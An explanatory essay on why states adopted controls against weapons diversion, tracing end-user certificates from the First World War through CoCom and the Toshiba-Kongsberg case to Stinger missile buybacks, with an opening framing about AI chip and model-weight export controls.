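# Why states adopted controls on weapons diversion out of self-interest, and what that implies for AI chips and model weights

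## What weapons diversion is and how to tell real compliance from paperwork

Weapons are diverted when they pass from a holder or use that the supplier approved to one it did not. Between 2005 and 2011, Bulgaria legally sold machine guns and rockets to Iraq, and Islamic State took most of them when it captured Mosul in June 2014. Part of that arsenal then turned up in Kobane, a town the group was trying to conquer, according to *Tackling (Arms)Diversion*, an article from the Brussels peace research institute GRIP. Weapons are also diverted through poorly guarded depots, forged certificates, smuggling, and governments that pass them on without permission, according to the United Nations' *The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (2020).

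Governments have tried to prevent diversion since the First World War, mostly because they feared rivals, feared for their own aircraft, or wanted to keep receiving aid, rather than because of the laws of war. This history is useful now because the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips since 2022 and faces its own diversion problem. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mainly from specialised AI chips. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on suitable chips.

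No treaty defines diversion. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Wood, 2020), a briefing for the UN's disarmament research institute, warned against defining it by authorisation alone, since a government can authorise a transfer that international law forbids. *Diversion Digest* (2018), from Conflict Armament Research, whose field teams record weapons in war zones, counts any loss from state control that ends with unauthorised users. By that measure, the teams had documented 11,093 cases in 23 conflict-affected countries since 2011. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, leaves out cases where the original exporter set no limits on re-export, meaning the transfer of imported goods to a third country. Under this definition, a supplier that sets fewer limits will record less diversion.

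### Four controls

In an end-user certificate, the buyer or the buyer's government states who will hold the goods and usually promises not to pass them on without consent. People have forged these certificates, and suppliers do not always check that a delivery reached the stated user. Some suppliers therefore carry out post-shipment inspections to check that the goods are still where the buyer promised to keep them.

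A buyback is an offer of money or goods to people who give up their weapons. Tracing means using a recovered weapon's serial number and marks to follow it through sales records to its last lawful holder. It fails if someone has filed off the marks or nobody kept a record. Stockpile security assistance is foreign money, training or equipment that helps a state guard, count or destroy its weapons.

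### What humanitarian law asks of a supplier

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, including the protection of civilians, and it applies to those who supply armies as well as the armies themselves. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige all states to "ensure respect" for that law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded from this that states have a duty regarding the arms they transfer, in *An effective Arms Trade Treaty is a humanitarian imperative*, a 2012 statement on the news site Scoop.

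The UN General Assembly made that duty more precise in *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), which entered into force in December 2014. Under Article 6(3), a state may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. On the reading Wood reports, knowledge requires reliable information that gives substantial grounds for belief, but not certainty. If Article 6 does not rule out an export, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security, and whether anyone could use them for a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. The exporter must consider ways to lower the risk, and must refuse the licence if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty does not define "overriding", which leaves a government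 that wants the sale some room to approve it.

Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty deals with diversion. Every state involved in a transfer must take measures to prevent it, and the exporter must assess the risk beforehand. But those measures "may include" certificates, assurances or a refusal, and the treaty only encourages governments to share what they know about traffickers and corrupt officials. Article 11 also covers only the weapons themselves, while Articles 6 and 7 also cover ammunition and parts. Governments can satisfy much of Article 11 by setting up an office and requiring a form, whatever mix of conviction and concern for reputation led them to join.

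Checking who holds a weapon is a different job from checking how the holder uses it. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can visit a barracks and count the rifles. Finding out whether soldiers fired those rifles at civilians takes witnesses, access to a war zone and a legal judgement on a government that is also a customer. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* gives the case of arms exported for domestic security that the buyer then uses in a foreign conflict. The treaty's preamble treats that change of use as diversion too, even though the user is the same. Most controls on diversion, however, are checks on the holder, so a supplier may know where every rifle is and still be arming an approved army that shells towns. A supplier that fears only for its own safety has good reason to fund counts of weapons but very little reason to fund investigations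 into their use.

### Seven motives and a decision rule

If humanitarian concern does not explain most controls, seven other motives might, and each should leave its own mark on what a state does.

| Motive | What the state wants | What to expect of it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | To keep a capability from a rival state | Strict checks wherever the rival might get the goods, indifference to leaks among friends, and a looser control once the rivalry fades |
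| Self-protection | To prevent the use of a diverted item against its own people, aircraft or forces | Spending its own money, even on other countries' depots, but only on the weapons that threaten it |
| Access | To keep receiving goods, aid, markets or membership that depend on control | Compliance as far as the supplier can see, slackening when the supplier stops looking or another seller appears |
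| Payment | Money or goods in exchange for giving up weapons | Handing over the worst stock first, holding out for a better price, stopping when the money stops |
| Accident | To avoid explosions and thefts at its own depots | Clearing old ammunition, most eagerly after a blast near a town, with little interest in exports |
| Crime | To reduce armed crime or rebellion at home | Marking, registering and tracing guns at home, and pressing other countries for their sales records |
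| Reputation | To look responsible abroad or avoid scandal at home | Visible measures soon after bad press, and fading effort as attention moves on |

Governments usually have several of these motives at once, and different motives sometimes predict the same behavior. A buyer that files tidy certificates may want the next shipment, a good reputation, or both. Observers can tell which by watching whether its behavior changes when one incentive disappears and the other stays.

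The motives fit into one rule. A state keeps up a control when the harm it avoids plus the benefits tied to control exceed the cost of the control plus lost sales and influence:

H + B > C + L

H is the harm avoided, which is the drop in the chance of an attack, theft or explosion multiplied by the damage such an event would do to that state. The denial, self-protection, accident and crime motives count toward H, and access, payment and reputation count toward B. C is what the control costs to run, and L is what the state loses in sales and influence.

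To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose a control on shoulder-fired missiles costs a supplier $7 million a year, $2 million directly and $5 million in lost profit on sales. It cuts the yearly chance that someone shoots down one of the supplier's own airliners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and such a loss would cost $500 million. H is then 2 per cent of $500 million, or $10 million, so the control is worth keeping even if B is zero. If the missiles threaten only another country's airliners, H is zero, and the supplier will drop the control unless B, the benefits tied to it, exceeds $7 million.

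L depends on what other suppliers do. GRIP warns that buyers who dislike inspections may turn to sellers with laxer laws or build their own arms industries. If all the main suppliers demand the same certificate, a buyer gains nothing by switching and L shrinks for every supplier, which gives each a selfish reason to want a common treaty.

The rule has a weakness in stockpile security, where it should work best. In a chapter on the subject, the Small Arms Survey concluded that diversion is largely self-inflicted through negligence, and that fairly cheap improvements in accounting, monitoring and physical security can often address it. So C is small and L is close to zero, yet depots still lose weapons. The most likely explanation is that particular people make the decisions, based on the costs and benefits to themselves rather than to the state. An officer who sells rifles from the store keeps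 the money, while other people face the danger from the rifles.

### Testing for real compliance

A state really complies when it makes a burdensome change in its conduct that it would not have made without the control or the incentive tied to it. Paper compliance is signing, reporting or legislating without a matching change in conduct.

National reports are a poor guide to whether a state's compliance is real or only on paper. Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, reviewed the reports that 153 states filed between 2014 and 2024 on the UN's Programme of Action on small arms, a set of political commitments from 2001. While 142 of the states described their laws, only 47 said that they collected information on diversion incidents linked to international transfers, 25 gave a number of incidents, and four gave more detail. Some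 governments do not gather the data and others think it too sensitive to publish, so a report without it does not show whether the state prevents diversion.

Fuller reports would not settle the matter either, because states choose which treaties to make and may choose ones that are easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replying to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with very little enforcement and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste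 of money, without considering that orchestras short of rehearsal may be choosing easier pieces.

A deep treaty obliges states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it, which makes cheating more tempting. The paper models two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a deal. The threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of suspending it for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

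Good compliance with an arms control agreement is little evidence that the agreement restrained anyone if its terms match what the parties already intended to do. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels when the United States was building none. Its successor allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides had planned.

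However, the later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this but argue that the Soviet system was falling apart, so its earlier arms production is no guide to what Moscow would have done without a treaty. They may be right, but their argument depends heavily on what would have happened without a treaty, which nobody can observe and a critic can easily revise afterwards. They suggest estimating it from the position at signing or from the trend before signing, and they call both estimates crude.

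Oil tanker rules show that compliance is easier to verify when inspectors can check equipment rather than behavior. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then began to require separate ballast tanks. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Inspectors in port could see a tank, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Likewise, inspectors can count the missiles in a depot more easily than they can judge how an army behaves.

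To judge whether a control on diversion changed a state's conduct, an analyst needs to know what the state was doing before and where it was heading, what it gave up in money, sales or freedom to arm its friends, and whether its conduct changed when the incentive arrived or went away. It also helps to know whether fewer weapons went missing, though outsiders often cannot find out. A state that has never exported a missile loses nothing by promising not to export one, and it will have a perfect record of compliance. A state that guards its depots because it fears an explosion has changed its conduct for a good reason, but the treaty it signed may not have contributed to the change.

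The premise of self-interest needs testing too, because some governments did act on humanitarian grounds. In 2007 Germany barred arms deliveries to four Mexican states over human rights concerns, at some cost to its own exporters and with no obvious gain to German security. GRIP reports that nearly half of the rifles Heckler & Koch sold to Mexico, officially for the Mexico City police, still ended up in those four states. Humanitarian concern had shaped the licence, but Germany announced on-site inspections only in 2015, after the case had become a public embarrassment.

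The clearest sign of a humanitarian motive would be a refusal to sell when the buyer is friendly, the likely victims live far away and no scandal is expected. Such refusals are hard to count because, as Giezendanner and colleagues point out, states do not report licence denials under the multilateral transparency instruments. The public record therefore probably understates how often governments have refused sales on principle.

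## 1914 to 2000: certificates to keep goods from the enemy

Governments' refusals to supply an enemy are much better documented than their refusals made on principle. In wartime and during the Cold War, they also had to stop neutrals and allies from passing goods on to the enemy, so they relied on written promises about where the goods would end up.

### Neutral traders in the First World War

In August 1914 the British navy began stopping neutral ships that might be carrying food or raw materials for Germany. By 30 August it had detained 52. Britain let most of them go, but merchants took a long time to prove that a cargo was for use at home, and in September Dutch overseas trade was coming to a halt (Kruizinga 2005, *Neutrality in the balance*).

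The Netherlands needed imported grain and could not defy Britain for long, but openly promising to cut Germany off might have provoked an invasion. A treaty guaranteed free traffic on the Rhine, and German war planners had decided to spare the Netherlands because they wanted a neutral "windpipe" for imports. The Dutch government therefore bought grain itself and guaranteed that this grain would stay in the country, but it refused to promise the same for everything on Britain's list.

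Dutch merchants and shipping companies got around the problem in November 1914 by founding a private company, the Netherlands Overseas Trust. Importers signed a contract promising not to re-export the goods to Germany or its allies, and paid a sizable deposit, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online's *Netherlands Overseas Trust (NOT)* (2014). British exporters could get a licence only by showing the trust's written consent to receive the goods, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1915). Ships carrying goods for the trust also had to stop at a British port for inspection. The Dutch cabinet stayed out of the arrangement so that it could tell Berlin it had promised nothing.

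Modern end-user certificates usually include the buyer's promise but not the deposit. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths 2010) compares three sets of international guidelines, none of which calls for a deposit.

The trust kept Dutch trade going, but at first it did little to starve Germany. Dutch farmers went on selling their own produce there. The trust's founders, many of whom traded with the Dutch East Indies, also got Britain to exempt colonial luxury goods, which they sold in Germany at great profit. Kruizinga finds that Dutch exports to Germany dried up only from 1916, when the Allies limited neutral countries' imports to prewar quantities. Rationing depended much less on merchants' honesty than promises did, because a country with no surplus has little to re-export.

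Switzerland set up a similar body in October 1915, the Société Suisse de Surveillance Économique. A member of the Swiss government presided over it. It passed Allied goods to 51 import syndicates, one for each branch of trade or industry, which guaranteed that their members would not re-export the goods. By 1918 it had about 500 staff, and about forty companies had paid fines for illegal exports, according to 1914-1918-online's *Société Suisse de Surveillance Economique (SSS)* (2015). The Swiss joked that its initials stood for "Souveraineté Suisse suspendue" (Swiss sovereignty suspended). In June 1939 the government was certain that foreign suppliers would impose conditions again if war came, according to the minutes in the Swiss Federal Council's *Überwachung der Ein- und Ausfuhr im Kriegsfall* (1939).

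### Certificates for sale in the Spanish Civil War

The Dutch and Swiss bodies were effective because the supplier could stop the next ship. No supplier had that power during the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939. European governments, including Germany and Italy, agreed in August 1936 not to arm either side, but Germany and Italy kept supplying General Franco's rebels. The Spanish Republic got arms from the Soviet Union and bought what it could from private dealers and from governments that wanted the money but didn't want to be blamed for the sales.

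Dealers supplying arms to the Republic in the Spanish Civil War needed a certificate naming a lawful destination, and diplomats and officials of several countries were willing to sell one. The historian Gerald Howson traced many of these deals in *Arms for Spain* (1998). Poland's arms export syndicate sold heavily to the Republic under papers that named other countries, mostly in Latin America, although Poland's rulers had little sympathy for the Republic's cause. A Greek manufacturer supplied the Republic with German-made arms while German pilots were fighting for Franco.

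Everyone who handled such a false certificate gained from it. The dealer made a sale, the official took a fee, and the exporting government earned foreign currency and had a document to show if anyone complained. Most of the sellers had no reason to fear a Spanish Republic with more rifles, so they had no motive to deny it weapons, and no supplier was threatening to cut them off.

### How CoCom's certificates worked

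In January 1950 the United States and its allies began to coordinate their restrictions on exports to the communist countries through a committee in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Early in 1951 its members adopted the import certificate and delivery verification system. Suppose that a Dutch factory wants to buy an American machine tool:

1. The factory asks the Dutch government for an import certificate and promises not to re-export or divert the machine without that government's approval. This step fails if the factory is a front and Dutch officials do not look closely.
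2. The factory sends the certificate to the American exporter, who submits it with an application for an export licence. American officials check the certificate, the goods and the buyer. This step fails if someone has forged the certificate or misdescribed the machine.
3. The exporter ships the machine, which may pass through a third country. A trader can redirect it there. From January 1955, members agreed not to let embargoed goods from another member pass through to the Soviet bloc without a transit authorisation certificate showing that the country of origin had approved the destination.
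4. When the machine arrives, the Dutch government issues a delivery verification, which certifies that the machine has come under Dutch export control. The exporter can pass this to the American authorities as proof of arrival. It is no proof of where the machine is a year later.

With an import certificate, a government that is not itself the customer vouches for a private importer, in addition to the importer's own promise. The system therefore depends on whether that government wants to know where the goods go.

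Governments dealt with forgery fairly well. They began sending copies of import certificates directly to one another, bypassing the trader. *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), an American staff study by the CFEP Drafting Group, concluded that this and other improvements had largely eliminated forged certificates. Yugoslavia, which was not a member of CoCom, let only five officials sign its certificates and gave CoCom their specimen signatures, according to the CIA. Other practices were looser. The United States accepted certificates that covered unlimited quantities for six months, and defended them in CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure*.

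About 80,000 tons of embargoed copper still reached the Soviet bloc in 1951, according to an estimate cited by the CFEP Drafting Group. That was the system's first year, so it is a harsh one to judge by, but the group also criticized understaffed agencies, officials who could not tell controlled items from uncontrolled ones, and ministries that cared more about promoting trade than restricting it.

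The Battle Act of 1951 let the United States put pressure on reluctant allies by threatening to end aid to any country that shipped strategic goods to the bloc. By mid-1955 the President had considered such shipments, worth $17.6 million in all, on eight occasions. He continued the aid every time, because ending it would have hurt American security more than the shipments did. Only Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, lost aid over its trade. It sold rubber to China and got no economic aid from Washington, though the aid was not withheld under the Act.

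The allies had more to lose from the controls than the United States did, so L in the decision rule was higher in Europe. Trade with the communist countries made up 1.7 per cent of American exports but 2 to 6 per cent of the trade of the larger European countries, according to early 1980s figures cited in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989). A bargain in August 1954 fits this pattern. The allies accepted the transit certificates, and Britain agreed to control its residents' deals in strategic goods held abroad, in return for a shorter list of banned goods. An earlier threat, which nobody believed, had achieved little. Washington got stricter enforcement by reducing the trade that the allies would lose if they complied.

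CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no penalties for members. Each government decided which exports to bring before the committee. In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, arguing that France already sold similar ones. Investigators found that French firms had exported them without asking CoCom. The committee still refused the American sale, because France never admitted to its own sales. Wrubel writes that the United States overlooked such evasions for decades because it feared breaking up the committee.

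### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, had revealed that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers, and Moscow wanted machines that could cut quieter ones. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics company Toshiba. The trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) sets out the goods and the lies about them:

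| Goods | What the exporter declared | What the goods were |
|---|---|---|
| Four Toshiba machines, 1981, $17.4 million | A simpler model, for an electricity utility in Leningrad | Milling machines that moved on nine axes at once and could shape propellers 30 feet across |
| Kongsberg controllers and software, 1981 | Equipment for less advanced machines at a civilian plant | The computers and programs that ran the nine-axis machines |
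| Four more Toshiba machines, 1983, $10.7 million | Drilling machines | Five-axis machines for milling large propellers |

CoCom banned the sale to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine declared two axes for machines that went into a Soviet shipyard. MITI, Japan's trade ministry, did not question the application or notice that the machines shipped were not the ones on the permit. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the companies had altered the machines to a lower specification and Kongsberg's staff restored them in Leningrad, so an inspector at the dock might have missed the difference too.

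Import certificates and delivery verifications did not help here, because they covered trade among friendly countries and these goods went straight to the Soviet Union. The Japanese and Norwegian authorities relied on what the exporters told them about the goods and their use. Wrubel reports allegations in the Japanese press that MITI officials had advised Toshiba on how to get around the rules.

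Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In the Japanese version, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened to expose it unless someone paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from a series of clues. The press broke the story in April 1987. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, which mostly shows how little anyone knew. Soviet designers were also making submarines quieter by other means.

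The American threat to market access was much more credible this time, because it would have hurt companies rather than an alliance. Toshiba sold somewhere between $2.3 billion and $4 billion of goods a year in the United States. Kongsberg was developing a missile for the US Navy and might have lost both that contract and other military customers. Members of Congress proposed import bans, and one smashed a Toshiba radio in public.

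The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. In papers collected in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), it argued that they would invite retaliation and weaken allied cooperation, and that it was better to "keep precise standards vague and discretion maximal" while holding out the possibility of severe punishment. Congress passed sanctions anyway in 1988. They barred the government from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg and the two subsidiaries for three years, according to the order in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*. They also barred imports from the subsidiaries, but Toshiba itself could still sell to American consumers.

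By then Japan had already acted. In May 1987 it banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. In September it passed a law that raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and the maximum ban on exporting from one year to three. The law also gave CoCom's controls a sound legal basis in Japan, which they had lacked since 1969, when a Tokyo court ruled that MITI could restrict exports only for economic reasons. The ministry had gone on applying the controls, and exporters rarely objected. Exporters now had to submit the original contract with their applications, and MITI increased its licensing staff from 40 to 103, according to the NOMOS Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed the reforms about three years after the scandal.

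Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and announced a law that would extend the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten and cover technology, services and goods in transit. Norwegian investigators had looked into eight people but charged only one before the two-year limit expired. Japan had a similar problem. The sale of the machines was too old to prosecute, so a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives only of later supplying parts and software, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

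Most of this looks like real compliance, at least in Japan. NOMOS counted at least five further criminal cases in the three years after the scandal, against no more than three in the previous thirty-five. The timing suggests that fear of losing the American market prompted the reforms, though public embarrassment also contributed and the two are hard to separate. Fear of the Soviet Union then helped keep the reforms in place. When European members wanted to relax CoCom's list in 1990, Japanese officials were more cautious, pointing to the Soviet Pacific fleet and to the islands that both Japan and the Soviet Union claimed.

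CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the rivalry behind it had ended. The import certificate procedure was still in US regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *U.S. Import Certificate and Delivery Verification Procedure*.

### Angola and the bought certificate

The Spanish problem returned in the wars of the 1990s. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, rejected its defeat in the 1992 election and resumed the war, and in September 1993 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to it. UNITA could pay for arms because it controlled diamond mines, but its brokers needed certificates from a government that was allowed to buy them.

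In March 2000 a Security Council panel of experts reported that President Mobutu of Zaire had supplied UNITA with certificates until he fell from power in 1997, and that the rebels had then turned to Togo and Burkina Faso. The panel said Togo's president received a share of the weapons in return. Both governments denied the charges. The panel identified Bulgaria as the main source of the arms, which Bulgaria disputed. A second UN team reported in December 2000 that most of the Togolese certificates in Bulgaria's files were forgeries copied from a genuine one, and that the weapons listed on them bore little relation to what Togo's small army needed.

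Officials need different checks for forged and bought certificates. They can expose a forgery by asking the government named on it, which is why sending copies directly worked for CoCom. If that government is complicit, it will confirm the certificate. The supplier then has to judge whether the order makes sense for that army, or inspect the weapons after delivery. Few exporters carried out such inspections before the 2000s.

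Bulgaria had little reason to take that trouble. UNITA posed no danger to it, so H was close to zero, and its arms factories had lost their Warsaw Pact customers, so L was large. B changed because Bulgaria wanted to join NATO, and its record of supplying wars under embargo had become an obstacle. It tightened its arms export law in 2002, the year NATO invited it to join.

### Why some promises held

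The wish to keep goods from an enemy explains who wanted these controls better than it explains who obeyed them. Norway bordered the Soviet Union and Japan had a territorial dispute with it, so both had reason to fear quieter Soviet submarines. Yet neither checked its exporters properly before 1987. A few firms made the profit while whole countries and their allies bore the danger, much as when an officer sells rifles from his own unit's stores.

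The threat of losing access explains compliance better, as long as the supplier can detect a breach and is willing to act on it. Britain could detect and act on breaches in 1914 because the ships had to pass its navy. In the 1950s the United States had a legal threat against its allies but valued them too much to use it, and it got more compliance by shortening the list of controlled goods. In Angola the UN had no market it could close to violators, and its panel reported who had signed the certificates more than six years after the embargo began. Sellers of AI chips now receive false certificates too, and they badly want the sales.

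Wealth and administrative capacity probably matter as well. Switzerland and Japan had officials who could run a licensing system once their governments chose to have one. This was less true of Zaire, so differences in motive don't explain the whole contrast. The comparison also omits diversions that nobody discovered, and the Toshiba sale might have stayed hidden if Wako Koeki had paid its representative in Moscow.

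## 1990 to 2003: buying back Stinger missiles in Afghanistan

While CoCom's members were arguing over machine tools, the United States was giving Stinger missiles to Afghan rebels fighting a Soviet occupation, with little control over where the missiles ended up. The Stinger is a missile that one person can fire from the shoulder and that homes in on the heat of an aircraft's engine. Weapons of this type are called man-portable air defence systems, or MANPADS. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had first sent the rebels the Soviet-designed SA-7, but they complained that its electronics often failed. In early 1986 a group of conservative senators told President Reagan that Stingers could make the rebels three to ten times better at destroying aircraft, according to *U.S. Sends New Arms to Rebels*, a newspaper report from that March.

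The missiles reached Afghanistan that autumn. The arms researcher Matt Schroeder, in *Global efforts to control MANPADS* (2007), cites an estimate that they had shot down nearly 270 Soviet aircraft by the time Soviet forces left in 1989. How much this mattered is disputed, and an article in the Small Wars Journal argues the missile had little or no effect on Moscow's decision to withdraw.

Washington knew that the missiles might be diverted. At about the same time, it was refusing to sell Stingers to Jordan and Saudi Arabia because it feared terrorists would get them. Stansfield Turner, the former CIA director who had started the Afghan arms pipeline, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The CIA's leaking pipeline* that he wouldn't be surprised if only 20 per cent of the weapons got through. In the decision rule, L was very large, because strict control would have meant giving up a chance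 to hurt the Soviet Union, and H looked small and distant.

The Soviet withdrawal reversed this. L fell almost to nothing, and the CIA now worried that terrorists or hostile governments would fire Stingers at American airliners and military aircraft. Iran had already bought 16 in 1987 and fired one at US helicopters. American investigators had also stopped agents of the Medellín drug cartel, the Irish Republican Army and Croatian separatists from buying Stingers, according to the Associated Press report *Stingers head shopping lists for world's warlords* (Sioux City Journal, 1993). Arms experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1992) also feared that China might obtain Stingers, copy them, and work out how its aircraft could evade them.

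### What the CIA paid

Schroeder dates the buyback to 1990. Official accounts of it are secret, so every figure comes from journalists, middlemen or former officials. *Ghost Wars*, the journalist Steve Coll's 2004 history of the CIA in Afghanistan, reports that President George H. W. Bush authorised the programme and President Clinton continued it. Pakistan's intelligence service, which had handed out the missiles during the war, made most of the purchases and earned a commission on each one. Ahmed Shah Massoud, the best-known rebel commander in the north, received eight Stingers, the only ones he ever got, in 1991, after the buyback had begun.

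The first reported sum for the buyback was $10 million. In July 1993 the New York Times reported that this effort had failed because Iran, North Korea and others were also bidding for the missiles, and that the CIA would spend about $55 million more. The total matches the roughly $65 million reported in *Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (1994), a shortened Washington Post story in the Roanoke Times. That was about twice the missiles' original cost.

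Offers started at around $65,000 to $70,000. Uli Schmetzer (1992), in *CIA Buying Back Missiles It Once Gave Away*, was told by Western diplomats that the agency would pay up to three and a half times the original $20,000 cost. A middleman's family told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn in 2002 that the early price had been $65,000, commission included. The offers then rose, and each rise shrank what a fixed budget could buy:

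| Period | US price per missile | Missiles that $10 million would buy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | Up to $70,000 | About 143 | Schmetzer |
| November 1993 | $68,000 | About 147 | Sioux City Journal |
| Mid-1990s | $80,000 to $150,000 | 125 down to 67 | Coll |
| October 2002 | $120,000 | About 83 | Dawn |

Reports of the competing price vary even more. An Afghan commander, Abdul Haq, told Schmetzer that Stingers were selling for $50,000 to $70,000, which would have made the CIA's offer competitive. Less than a year later, the Associated Press cited Pakistani press reports of more than $200,000. Either prices rose very quickly or sellers exaggerated some of these figures, since they gain by telling reporters that somebody else has offered more.

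### How many were missing

Coll puts the number of Stingers given to the rebels at 2,000 to 2,500. The Post story gives an estimate of 1,000, and US government auditors later wrote only of "hundreds". If Stingers did shoot down the 270 aircraft credited to them, the rebels fired at least roughly that many.

By March 1994 the CIA had recovered perhaps 50 to 100 missiles, according to the Post. In 1996 it estimated that about 600 were still missing. Schroeder gives the same number but takes it from Coll, so it is not a second estimate. On Coll's figures, the CIA no longer counted another 1,400 to 1,900 missiles as missing by then, but these include missiles that fighters had fired or lost as well as those the CIA had bought. Public figures are therefore not enough to work out how many missiles the money bought.

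Later estimates of the missing missiles also disagree. US intelligence thought that the Taliban, which then ruled most of Afghanistan, had about 100 in October 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*. A year later, Dawn's source said that more than 200 were still missing in the country, though he was close to the trade and stood to gain from more of it. Rahul Bedi, a defence journalist, told the broadcaster RFE/RL (2005) that some Stingers may never have left Pakistan because the officials who handled them kept them. If he is right, the service that the CIA was paying to find the missing missiles already had some of them.

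### Why some commanders sold and others waited

Afghan commanders were short of money after Washington and Moscow stopped sending weapons. In January 1992, a US official told the *Christian Science Monitor* ("As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market") that the drop in aid gave commanders more reason to sell their Stingers. The drop also made Stingers scarcer and more expensive, which gave richer commanders a reason to keep theirs.

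The missile's military value also affected whether commanders would sell. Schroeder attributes the poor results partly to the rebels' continuing fight against the Afghan air force, while Coll writes that commanders were willing to sell because aircraft played little part in the civil war. Both may be right, since the communist government's air force was a real threat until that government fell in 1992, and Coll is describing the mid-1990s. According to Haq, commanders also had reason to keep their Stingers because selling one meant losing prestige.

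A buyer known to be anxious drives up the price it pays. In an invented example, 100 missiles are missing. The holders of 60 would accept $70,000 each, and the holders of another 20 would accept $120,000 each. Buying the first 60 costs $4.2 million. If the buyer has to pay every seller $120,000, buying 80 costs $9.6 million, so the extra 20 in effect cost $270,000 each. The buyer can do better by collecting the first 60 at $70,000 and then raising its offer, but holders who have seen the price rise once will expect it to rise again, so their best move is to wait.

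The owners who hold out longest are also likely to be those with a use for the missile. A buyback collects first from people who would rather have the cash, and they may be the least likely to shoot at an airliner. A high American offer still helps when an owner refuses it, because a terrorist group then has to outbid the United States.

Generous offers also brought in weapons and parts the buyer had not sought. The family in Dawn's account entered the business by buying spare Stinger parts to sell to American officials in Islamabad. Jim O'Halloran, who edited a reference work on air defence, told RFE/RL that an earlier round of purchases had brought in all sorts of shoulder-fired missiles, including a handcart full from a farmer who drove away in an expensive car. That money was well spent if the weapons worked. But The Himalayan Times' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles* reports that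 when the Afghan intelligence service began a new round in January 2005, it offered to buy Stingers whether they worked or not.

### Somalia, Kandahar and Iraq

In Somalia the United States bought missiles for far less. The warlord Hussein Aideed had received about 43 SA-series missiles from Eritrea in 1998, and in 2003 he reportedly sold 41 of them to American operatives for $500,000, or about $12,000 each. Schroeder notes that Aideed still held most of the missiles and had made a truce with Ethiopia, whose aircraft he might have needed them against. UN investigators thought that Aideed may earlier have sold the two missiles that terrorists fired at an Israeli airliner near Mombasa, Kenya, in November 2002. A buyback that recovers 95 per cent of a stock does little good if the remaining 5 per cent includes the missiles used in an attack.

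Purchases resumed in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dawn reported that the US army had bought 26 Stingers around Kandahar for $120,000 each, about $3.1 million in all. American troops and helicopters were now in the country, so each missile was a greater threat than in 1992, and the United States paid more even though the missiles were a decade older. Some recovered Stingers had still worked when US officials tested them, according to the Los Angeles Times, but by 2005 O'Halloran thought that the rest were probably too old to be reliable. A UN disarmament programme collected only four Stingers.

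After Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003, looters carried off many of the roughly 5,000 shoulder-fired missiles in Iraqi depots. US troops set up collection points, and the United States offered $500 per missile and $250 per launcher. At $500 each, 300 missiles cost as much as one Stinger at the top Afghan rate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation* treats the $500 as evidence of how far prices can fall in exceptional circumstances, since early models normally cost several thousand dollars on the black market. Schroeder suspects that the offer was too low, and that insurgents who knew the market price held out or sold elsewhere. His view fits the results better. Public reports account for at least 300 missiles, about 6 per cent of what the depots had held, although the full total is secret and nobody knows how many of the 5,000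 were stolen. American aircraft overhead also gave insurgents a strong reason to keep their missiles.

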